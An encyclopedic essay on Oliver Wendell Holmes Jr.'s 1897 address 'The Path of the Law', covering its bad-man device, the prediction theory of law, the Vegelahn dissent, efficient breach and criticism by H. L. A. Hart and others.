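# Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "The Path of the Law" (1897) and its bad man

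## The 1897 address and its argument

"The Path of the Law" is an address on the nature and study of law by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1841–1935). He gave it at Boston University School of Law on 8 January 1897, and the *Harvard Law Review* printed it that March. Holmes argued that lawyers study law to predict when the courts will use the power of the state against someone. He warned against confusing law with morality and against supposing that judges reach their decisions by logic alone. To correct the first mistake, he proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, a person who cares only about what the courts will do to him.

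Holmes was fifty-five at the time and better known to lawyers than to the public. *The Common Law* (1881), his book on the historical roots of legal liability, had given him an international reputation. He accepted a Harvard professorship in 1882 and left it that December for a seat on the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, according to *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr* (1937), a memorial in the court's records. He was still an associate justice there in 1897, became chief justice in 1899, and served on the United States Supreme Court from 1902 to 1932.

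### The occasion and the text

The law school was dedicating a new home, a former church at 11 Ashburton Place in Boston. In *Holmes's Path*, the legal historian Seipp (1997) reconstructed the afternoon from letters and newspapers. The third-floor lecture room seated 500, and many students had to stand. The *Boston Daily Globe* named 253 of those present, including three federal judges, the state's attorney general, six members of the Harvard law faculty and 215 members of the Massachusetts bar. Although Holmes spoke as if to students, probably more than half the audience were practising lawyers, professors and judges, and Seipp thinks Holmes meant to shock them. They had already sat through more than an hour of prayer, fundraising and school history. Holmes read his text word for word to finish within an hour.

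That text had no title. In letters Holmes had called it "Legal Education" and "The Theory of Legal Study", and when the university printed it as a pamphlet, he asked for a title page that named only the occasion. The present title first appeared in February 1897, when students at the school published the address in their *Boston Law School Magazine*. The title echoes a passage in which Holmes describes two pitfalls beside the narrow path of legal doctrine, the mistakes about morality and logic. An Edinburgh journal published the address anonymously as "Law and the Study of Law".

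### Some legal background

Common law is the body of rules that judges in England, and later in the United States, built up case by case, as opposed to statutes passed by a legislature. Judges normally follow earlier decisions, called precedents, and lawyers look for the rules in published reports of cases. Much of the address concerns two branches of common law, contract and tort. Tort covers civil wrongs such as careless injury or slander.

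The usual common-law remedy for breach of contract is damages, money that a court orders one party to pay another for a loss. The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. It comes from equity, a body of law that developed in a separate English court. *Specific Performance*, a reference article, explains that judges generally grant it only where money would be inadequate, chiefly in contracts for land or a unique object.

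Philosophers of law disagree about what makes something law. Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts and not on whether it is morally good. Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, its best-known English defenders before Holmes, traced law to the commands of a sovereign. Natural law theory holds that law is necessarily connected to moral reason. Many nineteenth-century American lawyers believed something close to this and also had a good deal of confidence in logic. Holmes was attacking their creed, which Gordon describes in *The Path of the Lawyer*. They believed that the most abstract principles of legal science agreed with morals and natural justice, and that knowing these principles equipped a lawyer to act as a statesman as well as an advocate.

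### Prediction, morality and the fallacy of logical form

Holmes began by explaining why people pay for legal advice. Judges command the public force, and a client wants to know when he risks running into something so much stronger than himself. Lawyers work out the answer from old reports, treatises and statutes. A lawyer stating a case leaves out the white hat his client wore when he made the contract, because the hat will not affect what the court does. Holmes thought the whole body of rules was small enough to master, since the reports of a single generation restate nearly all of it.

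Holmes then argued that words like "duty" and "malice" bring moral meanings into legal reasoning, where they may not belong, and that the bad man's indifference to morality helps a student keep them out. He denied that he was speaking as a cynic, calling law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life." He asked his listeners to set morals aside only for the purpose of learning what the law is.

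He then asked what determines the content and growth of legal rules. He thought the answer did not depend on any theory of where law comes from. Even a whimsical despot's rulings would be worth studying for someone who wanted to predict the next one. Many lawyers believed that logic is the only force at work, which Holmes called the fallacy of logical form. He granted that law has causes and effects like everything else, and that one can reason about them, but he denied that anyone could work out a legal system like mathematics from general axioms of conduct. He recalled an eminent judge who never let a decision go until he was absolutely sure of it, and he complained that people blame judicial dissent as though one side had got its sums wrong.

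Holmes's argument is about how judges choose their premises. A court can present any result as a deduction, because it can always read an unstated condition into a contract and then apply it strictly. Logic does not determine whether to read the condition in. The judge decides that based on some belief about how a community or a class behaves, or some opinion about policy, often without realising it. For example, someone who honestly gives false and damaging information about a servant may escape liability, because courts have thought it more important that such information should flow freely. A man may open a business that he knows will ruin his neighbour's, because courts suppose that free competition serves the public. People in other times and places might weigh these interests differently.

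His fullest example is the employer's liability for accidents at work. Judges told juries that an employer need not pay an injured worker unless the employer had been negligent, but juries generally found for the worker when a case reached them. Holmes explained this as a half-conscious fight over policy, which deduction from the concept of negligence could not settle. Legal tradition limited liability to harm that a prudent man might have foreseen, while a very large part of the community wanted certain businesses to insure the safety of the people they dealt with.

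Holmes then sketched how one might settle the question. Tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, where a court could ask who should bear a single loss. By the 1890s most tort cases came from railroads and factories, which estimate their liability in advance and pass it on in their prices. The public therefore pays, and the question becomes how far it should insure the people whose work it uses. On that view, the occasional verdict for an employer arbitrarily interrupts the regular payment of damages, and the law might do better without it. But one could also argue that no payment should exceed the economic value of a life to the community. Holmes declined to say which way he would decide, though he imagined a return, "on a higher plane", to the early Germanic codes that set a price for each injury.

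All these examples concern rules that people were disputing or could easily dispute. They are good evidence that policy enters when judges create or stretch a rule, but weaker evidence that it matters in routine cases, where nobody contests the premise. Holmes's own argument requires many routine cases, because without them lawyers would have little basis for prediction.

### *Vegelahn v. Guntner*

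When Holmes made the remark about dissent and sums, he had himself dissented less than eleven weeks earlier in a labour case that much of his audience must have had in mind. Upholsterers in Boston had asked their employer, Frederick Vegelahn, for higher wages and a nine-hour day. He refused and fired their representative, George Guntner, and they went on strike. They posted a two-man patrol outside the factory from 6:30 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. to discourage replacements. Vegelahn asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding the patrol.

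Holmes heard the case first, sitting alone in June 1895. He forbade threats of harm and attempts to make workers break existing contracts, but he allowed peaceful persuasion. On appeal, in *Vegelahn v. Guntner* (October 1896), a majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court banned the patrol altogether. Justice Charles Allen wrote that intimidation need not involve threats of violence, and that the Constitution secured an employer's right to hire anyone willing to work at an agreed price.

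Holmes's dissent starts from the point, undisputed on the court, that judges often permit one person to injure another on purpose if there is a justification. What counts as a justification, he wrote, depends on "considerations of policy and of social advantage", which logic and agreed general propositions cannot settle. He gave the example of a man who opens a shop in a town too small for two, intending to ruin the existing shopkeeper. The newcomer is not liable, because courts accept that free competition benefits society more than it harms it. Holmes then argued that a contest over wages is competition in the same sense, and that acting in combination does not make lawful conduct unlawful. In his view, workers may combine, just as capital combines to buy labour as cheaply as it can, and may use argument, persuasion and the refusal of social contact, so long as they do not threaten force.

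Allen and Holmes disagreed partly about the facts. Allen thought that this patrol, together with the threats and social pressure around it, intimidated people. Holmes replied that two men walking up and down a sidewalk and speaking to passers-by do not necessarily threaten anyone, especially when an injunction already forbids threats. A judge who accepted everything Holmes wrote about policy could still have ruled for Vegelahn by reading the evidence as Allen did. But Allen supported the constitutional right to hire with a string of citations and did not explain its value to society. Holmes went on to criticise this habit at Boston University, where he suggested that fear of socialism had influenced judges without their knowing it. He added that some courts had found the economic doctrines of fifty years earlier in their constitutions.

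Holmes expected the dissent to prevent his promotion, and according to the court's memorial, the more conservative members of the bar came to regard him as unsafe. His view did not quickly become Massachusetts law. A later decision in the state, *Simon v. Schwachman*, treats peaceful picketing to force an employer to accept a closed shop, which employs only union members, as plainly unlawful before legislation of 1935.

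### History, statistics and economics

Holmes was as critical of tradition, the other usual explanation for a rule, as he was of logic. His example was theft. The purpose of the law is to prevent people from misappropriating others' property, and the harm is the same whether a thief takes a thing or keeps what the owner has entrusted to him. But early law hardly went beyond preventing violence, so a wrongful taking became part of the definition of larceny. Judges later extended the definition to cover possession gained by a trick, but no further, so legislatures had to create the separate crime of embezzlement for people who already held the property. In some jurisdictions, a thief on trial for larceny could still go free by arguing that he should have been charged with embezzlement, or the reverse.

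Holmes said it was "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that judges laid it down in the time of Henry IV (1399–1413), and worse if the original grounds had vanished and the rule survived by blind imitation. He had in mind trespass *ab initio* ("from the beginning"), a doctrine that treats someone who enters or takes possession lawfully, and then misbehaves, as a wrongdoer from the start. The doctrine had troubled him in *Commonwealth v. Rubin*, a Massachusetts case of March 1896. A delivery boy had handed a horse to the defendants in one county on their promise to deliver it to its purchaser, and they were found with it in another. Their lawyer argued that the doctrine placed the crime in the first county, so they had been tried in the wrong one. To uphold the convictions, Holmes persuaded his colleagues to disregard two Massachusetts decisions and a line of English cases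 going back to 1410. He maintained that the doctrine had begun as a mere presumption about evidence.

Seipp reexamined the 1410 case and found that Holmes had misread it. A landlord had lawfully entered his tenant's house to inspect for damage, but had then stayed the night, which he had no right to do. Both sides admitted these facts, so the judges did not need a presumption about evidence. They were trying to fit wrongful staying into a law that recognised only wrongful entry. Seipp also points out that no judge of the time was more likely than Holmes to cite fifteenth-century cases.

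Holmes wanted lawyers to study history as a first step. He compared an old rule to a dragon. Once history has brought it into the daylight, one can count its teeth, and must then kill it or tame it. For this second step he looked to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". From economics, people learn to compare what a rule gains with what it gives up. Statistics might show whether punishment deters. Holmes reasoned that if criminals are born to crime, threatening them with prison is pointless, but if crime spreads by imitation, punishment may help keep it out of fashion. Comparisons of crime in crowded cities and thinly populated places seemed to favour imitation. He still considered the question open, and he doubted that anyone yet had more than "a blind guess" that the criminal law did more good than harm.

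He also showed how a rule's purpose can decide a case. Someone who openly uses a path across another's land for twenty years without permission may gain a right to it. Suppose the owner gave permission to someone he mistook for the user's agent. If the rule exists to penalise neglectful owners, this owner should win, because he was not neglectful. Holmes preferred to base the rule on people's attachment to what they have long enjoyed, in which case the user might win.

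Holmes was still not an eager reformer. Gordon observes that he was slow to innovate as a judge, and that he took from science mainly lessons about scarcity and the limits of social intervention. Holmes said in the address that he venerated the law, and he ended by recommending legal theory as a source of happiness that a corporate lawyer's income could not provide.

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, heard the address on Friday and wrote to Holmes on Monday, urging him to change his remarks about history before publication. Thayer asked him to consider what would happen if "the mob of judges who know so little" followed his lead and dropped old precedents because they could not see the sense in them. Holmes promised to think about it. A month later he answered that a reader would not misunderstand him as a hearer might and that a speech should appear as its author gave it, and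 he changed nothing. The horse case suggests that Thayer had reason to worry, since even Holmes, who knew the old reports well, had discarded a line of precedent because he was mistaken about its origin.

Jabez Fox, a judge who taught at Boston University, published a reply in the *Boston Law School Magazine* that March. He wrote that judges already decided cases by their ideas of the general good. Under the regime Holmes proposed, he argued, one judge might take John Stuart Mill as his guide, another Herbert Spencer and another Karl Marx, and the courts would soon retreat to precedent. Holmes had only a partial answer. He asked judges to state what end a rule serves and why anyone should want it, which at least exposes the choice to criticism. But he offered no method for choosing between ends, and he had told his audience that on such questions a decision can only embody the preference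 of a particular body at a particular time and place.

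## The bad man as a test for separating law from morality

Holmes recommended the bad man's point of view to those who "want to know the law and nothing else". The bad man cares only about the material consequences that knowing the law lets him predict, mainly paying money and going to jail. The good man also finds reasons for what he does in "the vaguer sanctions of conscience", whether or not any law applies. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He limited the device to learning and understanding the law, and allowed that the line between law and morals might hardly matter from some wider point of view.

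Strasser points out in *Holmes on Law and Morality* that the bad man will often obey the law, because he has as much reason as anyone to stay out of court. He is therefore not necessarily a criminal. Strasser also observes that Holmes's good man responds to sanctions too, since his conscience will punish him if he does wrong. The bad man's conscience either misjudges what is wrong or fails to trouble him about it.

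### Where the bad man came from

Holmes had used a similar figure in *The Common Law* in 1881. To explain conditions in contracts, he took the viewpoint of someone with "no scruples" about doing anything he could do without legal consequences. For that person, the main effect of a contract is a greater or lesser chance of having to pay money. In 1897 Holmes called this figure the "bad man" and applied his viewpoint to the whole of law.

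Seipp conjectures that a fictional lawyer helped inspire Holmes's bad man. In 1896 Melville Davisson Post, a young West Virginia lawyer, published *The Strange Schemes of Randolph Mason*, seven stories about a New York lawyer who tells clients how to do terrible things without legal punishment. In the best-known story, a client murders his blackmailing wife and dissolves her body in sulphuric acid. The judge has to let him go because New York law did not allow circumstantial evidence alone to prove that a killing had taken place.

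Holmes could have known of Post's book while he was writing the address, since a Boston magazine for lawyers reviewed it in October 1896. But Seipp found nothing in Holmes's letters, reading notebook or booksellers' receipts to show that he had read it, although the notebook did not record short stories. The book might explain why Holmes turned an abstract point into a character, but not the point itself, which was already fifteen years old.

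### The argument

Holmes did not set out his premises in order, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules still wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.
2. He therefore has a practical reason to find out what the courts will do, and he can do so without sharing anyone's moral views.
3. Courts enforce some laws that enlightened opinion condemns, so a rule can be both law and wrong.
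4. Lawyers use words such as "right", "duty" and "malice" in both a legal and a moral sense, and easily slide from one to the other in the middle of an argument.
5. A lawyer who wants only the legal sense should therefore keep only what would matter to the bad man.

Holmes considered an objection to the third premise. No legislature would dare to pass some laws, because people would rebel, and this might suggest that morality limits law. He replied that the limit does not match any system of morals. He had once heard Professor Agassiz say that a German population would rise up if two cents were added to the price of a glass of beer. A statute adding the two cents would fail because nobody could enforce it, whether or not it was wrong.

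The premises make a good case for using the bad man as a check on one's reasoning. But Holmes went further, saying that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" of what a court will do to someone. That claim requires another premise, that whatever the bad man ignores is not part of the law. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his intended conclusions, and this looks like an example. Holmes supported the extra premise only with his cases.

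### Fines, taxes and mills

Suppose the state charges $100 for doing a certain thing, and may call the charge either a fine or a tax. Holmes thought the bad man would not care which, unless one carried some further legal disadvantage. As support, he cited the many court arguments over whether a statutory charge was a penalty or a tax, since the answer decided whether the conduct was legally wrong.

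Those arguments could support the opposite conclusion. Lawyers would have little reason to argue over the label if nothing depended on it. When something does, the bad man has to learn what the court counts as wrongdoing before he can work out what he will suffer.

Holmes's second pair of cases came from property. The mill acts let a mill owner dam a stream and flood a neighbour's land if he paid for the damage. Conversion is the wrongful treatment of someone else's property as one's own. If the owner cannot get the property back, the wrongdoer pays its fair value as assessed by a jury, just as someone does for a lawful taking. Holmes asked what legal difference it makes to call one taking right and the other wrong.

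Holmes admitted two differences between a wrongful taking and a lawful one that must be paid for. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, so a man hired to help with a wrongful taking could not expect a court to award him his wages. And if two people wrongly take goods worth $100 and one has to pay the whole sum, he cannot recover $50 from the other. Holmes called these doctrines "somewhat insignificant" and thought the law could abolish both without much disturbance. Perhaps it could, but while they existed, judges attached consequences to a wrong that they did not attach to a price. Holmes also left criminal law out of this comparison, and a prison sentence would have made the difference much harder to dismiss.

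Oddly, the bad man wants to know only what the courts will do. Strasser notes that a person who pays a $100 fine may also lose customers or friends, which a selfish man would mind. Such a man would also want to know his chances of escaping detection or bribing the judge. Strasser thinks Holmes left these concerns out on purpose, because otherwise one could not tell whether someone was responding to the law or to his neighbours. Perry (2000), in *Holmes versus Hart*, sees the bad man as a human archetype of the kind the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described, but concedes that Holmes never discusses a realistic calculation of self-interest. Strasser thinks this concession undermines the comparison with Hobbes. Strasser's reading fits the text better. Although the bad man is not a realistic selfish person, he helps separate the influence of the courts from other pressures on behaviour.

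### Malice

Malice is the clearest case of a word that misled a judge. About three hundred years before the address, a parson preached a sermon that repeated a story from Foxe's *Book of Martyrs* about a man who had helped to torture a saint and then died in torment. The story was wrong, and the man, who was alive and in the congregation, sued. Chief Justice Wray told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had told the story innocently and without malice.

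Wray took malice to mean ill will. By 1897, Holmes said, nobody doubted that a man could be liable for damaging falsehoods he told without ill will. A lawyer would still call the conduct malicious, but in Holmes's opinion the word meant only that the conduct was plainly likely to cause harm in the circumstances the speaker knew about. A student who read "malice" in its moral sense would therefore give his client bad advice.

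Holmes found the same confusion in the idea that a contract is a meeting of minds. Suppose two people sign a contract for a lecture that mentions no date. One thinks the lecture must take place within a week, and the other thinks it can take place whenever the lecturer is ready. A court will say "within a reasonable time", and both are bound to something neither intended. Holmes concluded that a contract depends on whether the parties said the same thing. He often wondered whether the law would gain by dropping every word with a moral meaning.

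Holmes could not have eliminated every inquiry into states of mind so easily. In his own example, an employer who gives false information about a servant escapes liability only if he spoke honestly. The bad man has to take an interest in honesty there, if only because the court will examine it.

### Contract as a choice between performing and paying

Holmes said that a contractual duty at common law is a prediction that whoever breaks the contract will have to pay damages, "and nothing else". He spoke of "committing" a contract, as one commits a tort. Both make a person liable to pay, but someone who commits a contract can avoid paying by bringing about what he promised.

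Suppose the bad man has promised to sell goods for $100. They are worth $130 to the buyer, who will lose $30 if they do not arrive. Before delivery, another buyer offers $150.

| What happens | Seller ends with | First buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers, and the buyer keeps the goods | $100 | $30 |
| Seller sells to the rival and pays damages | $150 − $30 = $120 | $30 |
| A court orders delivery, and the buyer resells to the rival | $100 | $50 |
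| Buyer releases the seller from the contract for $40 | $150 − $40 = $110 | $40 |

If damages are the only remedy, breach leaves the seller $20 better off and the buyer no worse off than if he had received the goods. If the rival had offered only $125, the seller would have ended with $95 by breaching, so the bad man would have kept his promise.

Specific performance changes who gets the extra $20. The buyer can insist on the goods and resell them, so he will not release the seller for less than $50 if he knows about the rival and can resell without expense. Otherwise, they might settle on any sum between $30 and $50. Either way, the goods can reach the rival.

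Holmes knew that specific performance was awkward for him. He granted that it made sense to speak of a duty where a court of equity will imprison someone for disobeying its order, but he did not want to base a general theory on "the exception". Seipp points out that Holmes had written an opinion ordering specific performance three days before the address. The bad man would still take such orders into account, since he dislikes prison. But they contradict the words "and nothing else", unless the claim is limited to common law and excludes equity.

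Holmes cited *Bromage v. Genning*, a 1616 case about a promise to grant a lease, as historical support. The judge Edward Coke said that specific performance would defeat the intention of the person who made the promise, who meant to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes conceded that courts of his time would not go so far. The case is weaker support than it looks, because Coke was then unsuccessfully challenging the jurisdiction of Chancery, the main court of equity. Brooks (2006) adds in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* that the judges also worried that they could only imprison the man if he refused to grant the lease.

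### Harriman and Pollock

Edward Harriman, a young Boston University graduate who taught at Northwestern University, heard the theory a year before the audience in Boston did. Holmes wrote to him in January 1896, hoping he would include it in his forthcoming book on contracts. Harriman replied politely that Frederick Pollock and F. W. Maitland, in their new history of English law, credited the common law with more equitable ideas of contractual obligation than Holmes would admit, and he left the theory out. Holmes then told the Boston audience that Harriman had been misled in his "very able little book", and sent him the address. Harriman remained unconvinced and wrote that there were historical arguments on both sides.

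Pollock, an English jurist and a close friend of Holmes, was harder to answer. He pointed out that German law treated specific performance as the normal remedy and damages as the exception, as had the oldest English writs for contracts. He also asked how it could be wrong to persuade a man to break his contract if breaking it was one of two lawful choices. Yet courts did treat such persuasion as a wrong, and Holmes himself, in the *Vegelahn* strike case, had forbidden the strikers to persuade people to break existing contracts.

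Holmes could have answered that the persuader's liability is another consequence for a bad man to predict. In the sale above, a rival who knows about the first contract and talks the seller out of it should expect that he may be sued. But predicting the liability does not explain why judges would impose it on him for encouraging someone to use an option. The obvious explanation is that they regard the breach as a wrong. Thirty years later Pollock was still teasing Holmes about the theory: "No doubt it might be the law in some other planet."

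Pollock also argued that if the obligation were to perform or pay, a plaintiff should have to complain of failure both to perform and to pay. Nadler (2021), in *Freedom from Things*, reasonably answers that the plaintiff is entitled to have a court decide the amount, so a sum the defendant picks for himself does not end the claim.

### Efficient breach

In the 1970s legal scholars who used economics revived the choice between performing and paying under the name "efficient breach". Brooks quotes an early statement from 1970 by Robert Birmingham, who wrote that "Repudiation of obligations should be encouraged where the promisor is able to profit" after fully compensating the other side. In the sale above, breach moves the goods from someone who values them at $130 to someone who will pay $150, and nobody loses. *Tortious Interference and the Law of Contract* (Varadarajan, 2001) traces the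 theory back to Holmes, and the judge and scholar Richard Posner credited Holmes with seeing that signing a contract gives a person the option to break it.

Holmes probably did not mean to endorse efficient breach. Perillo (2000), in *Misreading Oliver Wendell Holmes on Efficient Breach and Tortious Interference*, argues that he has been misread, and Brooks agrees. Their best evidence is an 1872 passage in which Holmes wrote that no legal duty exists if the law intends to allow someone "an option at a certain price". Brooks concludes that Holmes saw breach as a wrong that required compensation. He adds that Holmes, as a Supreme Court justice, thought the Constitution let a state make breach of contract a crime, which would be a strange position for someone who wanted to encourage breach.

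The 1872 article is less decisive than this suggests. O'Gorman, in *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law*, quotes another part, where Holmes says that some contracts, such as those to pay money, may create no duty in the strict sense. O'Gorman infers that Holmes already thought there was only a duty to pay damages. So Holmes may well have believed in the option, but he did not say, in 1872 or in 1897, that people ought to use it whenever they can profit. Birmingham's claim is about what the law should encourage, whereas Holmes was describing what a court would do.

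Efficiency also does not require that the seller choose between performing and paying. Brooks distinguishes the power to make that choice, which promisors have always had, from a right to make it. He proposes giving the choice to the buyer, who could demand either the goods or what the seller saves by not delivering them. In the example, the seller would give up the rival's $150 by delivering. The buyer would rather have that $150 than goods worth $130 to him, so the goods still go to the rival, and the buyer gains $50 after paying the price.

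The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann asked why the choice between performing and paying should be limited to contract. By the same reasoning, he suggested, everyone could be said to have an option to violate any law, so long as he accepts the consequences. Nadler, who defends the choice, replies that contract is special because each party acquires a right to the value of the thing promised. Holmes could not have given this reply, because he had applied the bad man to legal duty in general.

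### The puzzled man

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the distinction between the law as it is and the law as it ought to be, a view he attributed to Holmes among others. But in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he rejected using the bad man to draw it. Hart asked why legal theorists should not pay at least as much attention to the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. Lawyers have many such clients. Rodes likewise complains in *Non-Representational Jurisprudence* that Holmes's advice leaves out people who want to deal lawfully with their associates.

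Hart also answered the question about fines and taxes. Both take the same money, but a fine presupposes that someone has broken a rule meant to guide his conduct, and a tax does not. He admitted that the distinction can blur. If inflation makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully, they may come to think of it as a tax, and they offend more often because they no longer take the rule seriously as a standard. This example supports Hart's distinction, because one cannot describe the change in terms of the payment alone.

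In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of the same book, Hart argued that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats will produce the idea of a rule. Someone watching traffic from outside might learn that cars are likely to stop at a red light. Drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and to criticise those who do not. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

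Perry holds that any adequate theory must consider how a legal system looks to at least some of the people inside it. The bad man seems to qualify, since he lives under the law like everyone else, so a theorist would need a reason to prefer the puzzled man's view to his. Shapiro (2000), in *The Bad Man and the Internal Point of View*, replies that Hart's internal point of view is the attitude of someone who accepts the rules, not the view of just anyone inside the system. The law imposes obligations from that point of view, which the bad man does not share. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, adds that people can accept a rule without thinking it morally legitimate, so Hart could put obligation back into the theory and still separate law from morals.

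Shapiro's argument is stronger, at least against the claim that duty is nothing but a prediction. The bad man can still help a student who is tempted to read "malice" as spite. Goldberg and Zipursky (2006), in *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View*, find that Holmes's account of duty and his picture of tort as a way of shifting losses have had "radically different fates". Hart's criticism discredited the account of duty for most philosophers, while the picture of tort remained influential.

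### Why people obey

In 1951 the Harvard law professor Henry Hart (not H. L. A. Hart) pointed to good men who do what the law requires even when nobody is watching. If law is only what the bad man fears, it is hard to say what these men are obeying. How many such people there are is a separate, factual question. Posner, whom Strasser quotes, thought there might not be many who comply purely out of respect for law, since habit, reputation, conscience and sympathy for possible victims lead most people to comply anyway.

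The psychologist Tom Tyler tested this in Chicago and published the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later, asking how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. Personal morality was the strongest influence on whether they complied. The belief that legal authorities were legitimate and deserved obedience also predicted compliance, even after Tyler controlled for how likely people thought they were to get caught. The second interviews let him check whether earlier attitudes predicted later behaviour, but he still relied on what people admitted.

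These results count against the idea that most people are bad men. As Frederick Schauer argued in *The Force of Law* (2015), they are weaker evidence that most people are puzzled men. Someone who refrains from shoplifting because he thinks it wrong would do the same if no law forbade it. Evidence of obedience to law as such has to come from cases where the law requires something that people neither want to do nor think right, and where they do not expect punishment. Schauer thought such obedience was less common than philosophers assumed, so coercion deserved a larger place in legal theory than Hart had given it. Dworkin reports in *Hart and the Concepts of Law* (2006) that Schauer had earlier made a related complaint, citing the puzzled man as a sign of Hart's lack of interest in practical matters.

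Later research has replicated Tyler's main correlation but has not established its cause. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017). They found that people who regard the police as legitimate generally report obeying the law more, but that researchers had not shown that fairer treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding.

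## Law as a prediction of what courts will do

Holmes explained what law is through the bad man, who asks only what the courts will do to him. He defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious", and a legal duty as a prediction that a court's judgment will make a man suffer if he does or omits certain things. He thought even statutes and textbooks fit this definition, because they put rules in general terms to make the prophecies easier to remember.

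### From 1872 to 1915

Holmes had published the idea in 1872, in an unsigned book notice that summarised his Harvard lectures on jurisprudence. He argued against John Austin's theory that law consists of a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. Grey (1989), in *Holmes and Legal Pragmatism*, quotes his alternative: "The only question for the lawyer is, how will the judges act?" For Holmes, a constitution, statute, custom or precedent is a source of law if lawyers can generally rely on it to influence a judge. "The blandishments of the emperor's wife" might also influence a judge, but Holmes excluded them because nobody can base a general forecast on them.

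Even in 1872, Holmes did not count every accurate prediction of a court's decision as a statement of law. A lawyer who hears that the judge owes the plaintiff a favour can better predict the ruling, but he has learned nothing about the law.

Holmes also used the theory as a justice of the United States Supreme Court. In *American Banana Company v. United Fruit Company* (1909), one American fruit company accused another of getting Costa Rican soldiers to seize its plantation, and sued under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law. Holmes, writing for the court, held that the act did not cover what people did in other countries. He described law as a statement of when the courts will use public force against people, but added that the word usually covers only those "prophecies or threats" that concern people within the courts' power. This definition did little to decide the case, because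 United Fruit was an American company and therefore within the power of American courts. To reach his result, Holmes also had to presume that legislators mean their statutes to apply only in their own territory.

Holmes returned to the bad man when he discussed the case in a November 1915 letter to Felix Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor. Seipp quotes him advising anyone who did not want to mix up law with morals to "be a bad man" and ask only "what will happen (through the courts) if I do so and so." Holmes said that a philosopher may mix the two, but a lawyer may not.

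### The link to pragmatism

Holmes worked out the theory while he was attending the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the philosophy of pragmatism began. Its other members included Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. *The Pragmatist Tradition* (Haack, 2018) explains Peirce's main idea, that understanding a concept such as hardness requires asking what people would experience if it applied. If a stone is hard, for example, most things will not scratch it. Holmes treated duty similarly, asking what would happen in court to someone who ignored it.

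In a 1942 article, the philosopher Max Fisch connected Holmes's prediction theory to Peirce's method. Grey accepts that the theory fits the method, but points out that Bentham's and Austin's approach to law could have led Holmes to the same analysis. Grey thinks Holmes was a pragmatist mainly because he designed his theory to help private lawyers advise clients, and meant people to judge it by how well it did that.

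The historical evidence connecting Holmes to pragmatism is mixed. Holmes called James's version of pragmatism "humbug", though late in life he greatly admired a book by John Dewey, another pragmatist. Novick, in *Justice Holmes's Philosophy*, calls Holmes a "scientific realist" and thinks this is close to the opposite of a pragmatist. It is also unclear who influenced whom, since Peirce did not print his idea until several years after Holmes's book notice and wrote his account of the club from memory much later. Grey's point about the theory's purpose does not depend on either question, and it helps explain what Holmes was claiming.

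### A definition, an analysis of duty, or a description of legal advice

One can read Holmes as defining law, as analysing what "duty" means, or as describing what a lawyer sells to a client. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

The prediction theory is too narrow as a definition of law. Grey notes that it leaves out people's belief that the law is legitimate, which helps distinguish law from other kinds of pressure. Holmes himself gave an example in 1870 that is hard to fit into this definition. He argued that international law belongs in legal study because lawyers do study it, even though a country that breaks it may face a war instead of a court. Courts also depend on other people to carry out their orders, as Luban illustrates with the difficulty of collecting a small-claims judgment from an unwilling defendant. A bad man who cared about consequences would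 therefore also have to predict what sheriffs and police will do, so Luban denies that the prediction theory follows from the bad man's point of view. The bad man's point of view does not follow from the theory either, since people could have a moral obligation to obey whatever the courts are going to enforce.

H. L. A. Hart pointed out a different problem for the analysis of duty in *The Concept of Law*. It makes sense to say that a man had an obligation but no chance of suffering for breaking it, because he had fled the country or bribed the court. If "obligation" meant a prediction of suffering, that would be a contradiction. Holmes could reply that he meant what a court would do if the fugitive were in front of it, but this doesn't answer the case of the bribed court, which would let the man go. Hart's wider complaint, that people who accept a rule treat it as a reason to act, also applies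 to this claim about duty.

Holmes was not consistent about duty either. In 1872 he denied that a duty exists where the law only charges a price, as it does with a tariff on iron. On that view, someone who only has to pay damages has not broken a duty. But if a duty is a prediction that a judgment will make someone suffer, liability for damages is enough to create a duty. Grey finds both positions in the address, because of what Holmes concedes there about court orders backed by prison.

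Holmes's view is much easier to defend if he was describing legal advice. He introduced prediction by explaining why people pay lawyers, and in his letter to Frankfurter he also limited the advice to lawyers. Grey concedes that lawyers also negotiate and design transactions, but replies that advising on what courts will do is their distinctive work.

Advice about consequences could also cover the chance of getting caught. In 1997 Luban put the share of American tax returns chosen for random audit at two percent. If a client asked what he owed and his lawyer quoted that figure, the lawyer would be explaining how to evade the law. This is a good reason to limit the prediction to what a court would do if the case came before it. With that limit, the description is plausible but modest. Most Boston lawyers would already have known that clients want forecasts. Holmes shocked people by saying that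 a duty was "nothing but" a forecast, and Grey's defence does not cover that claim.

### The judge who has to decide

In *American Banana*, lawyers for both companies could try to predict how the Supreme Court would rule, but Holmes, as one of the justices, could not settle the question by predicting his own ruling. The problem, Luban explains, is that a judge who did this could never be wrong, since any answer he gave would become the right one. Felix Cohen, a legal realist, had made this objection by 1937, when he wrote that a judge asking a question of law is not trying to predict his own behaviour.

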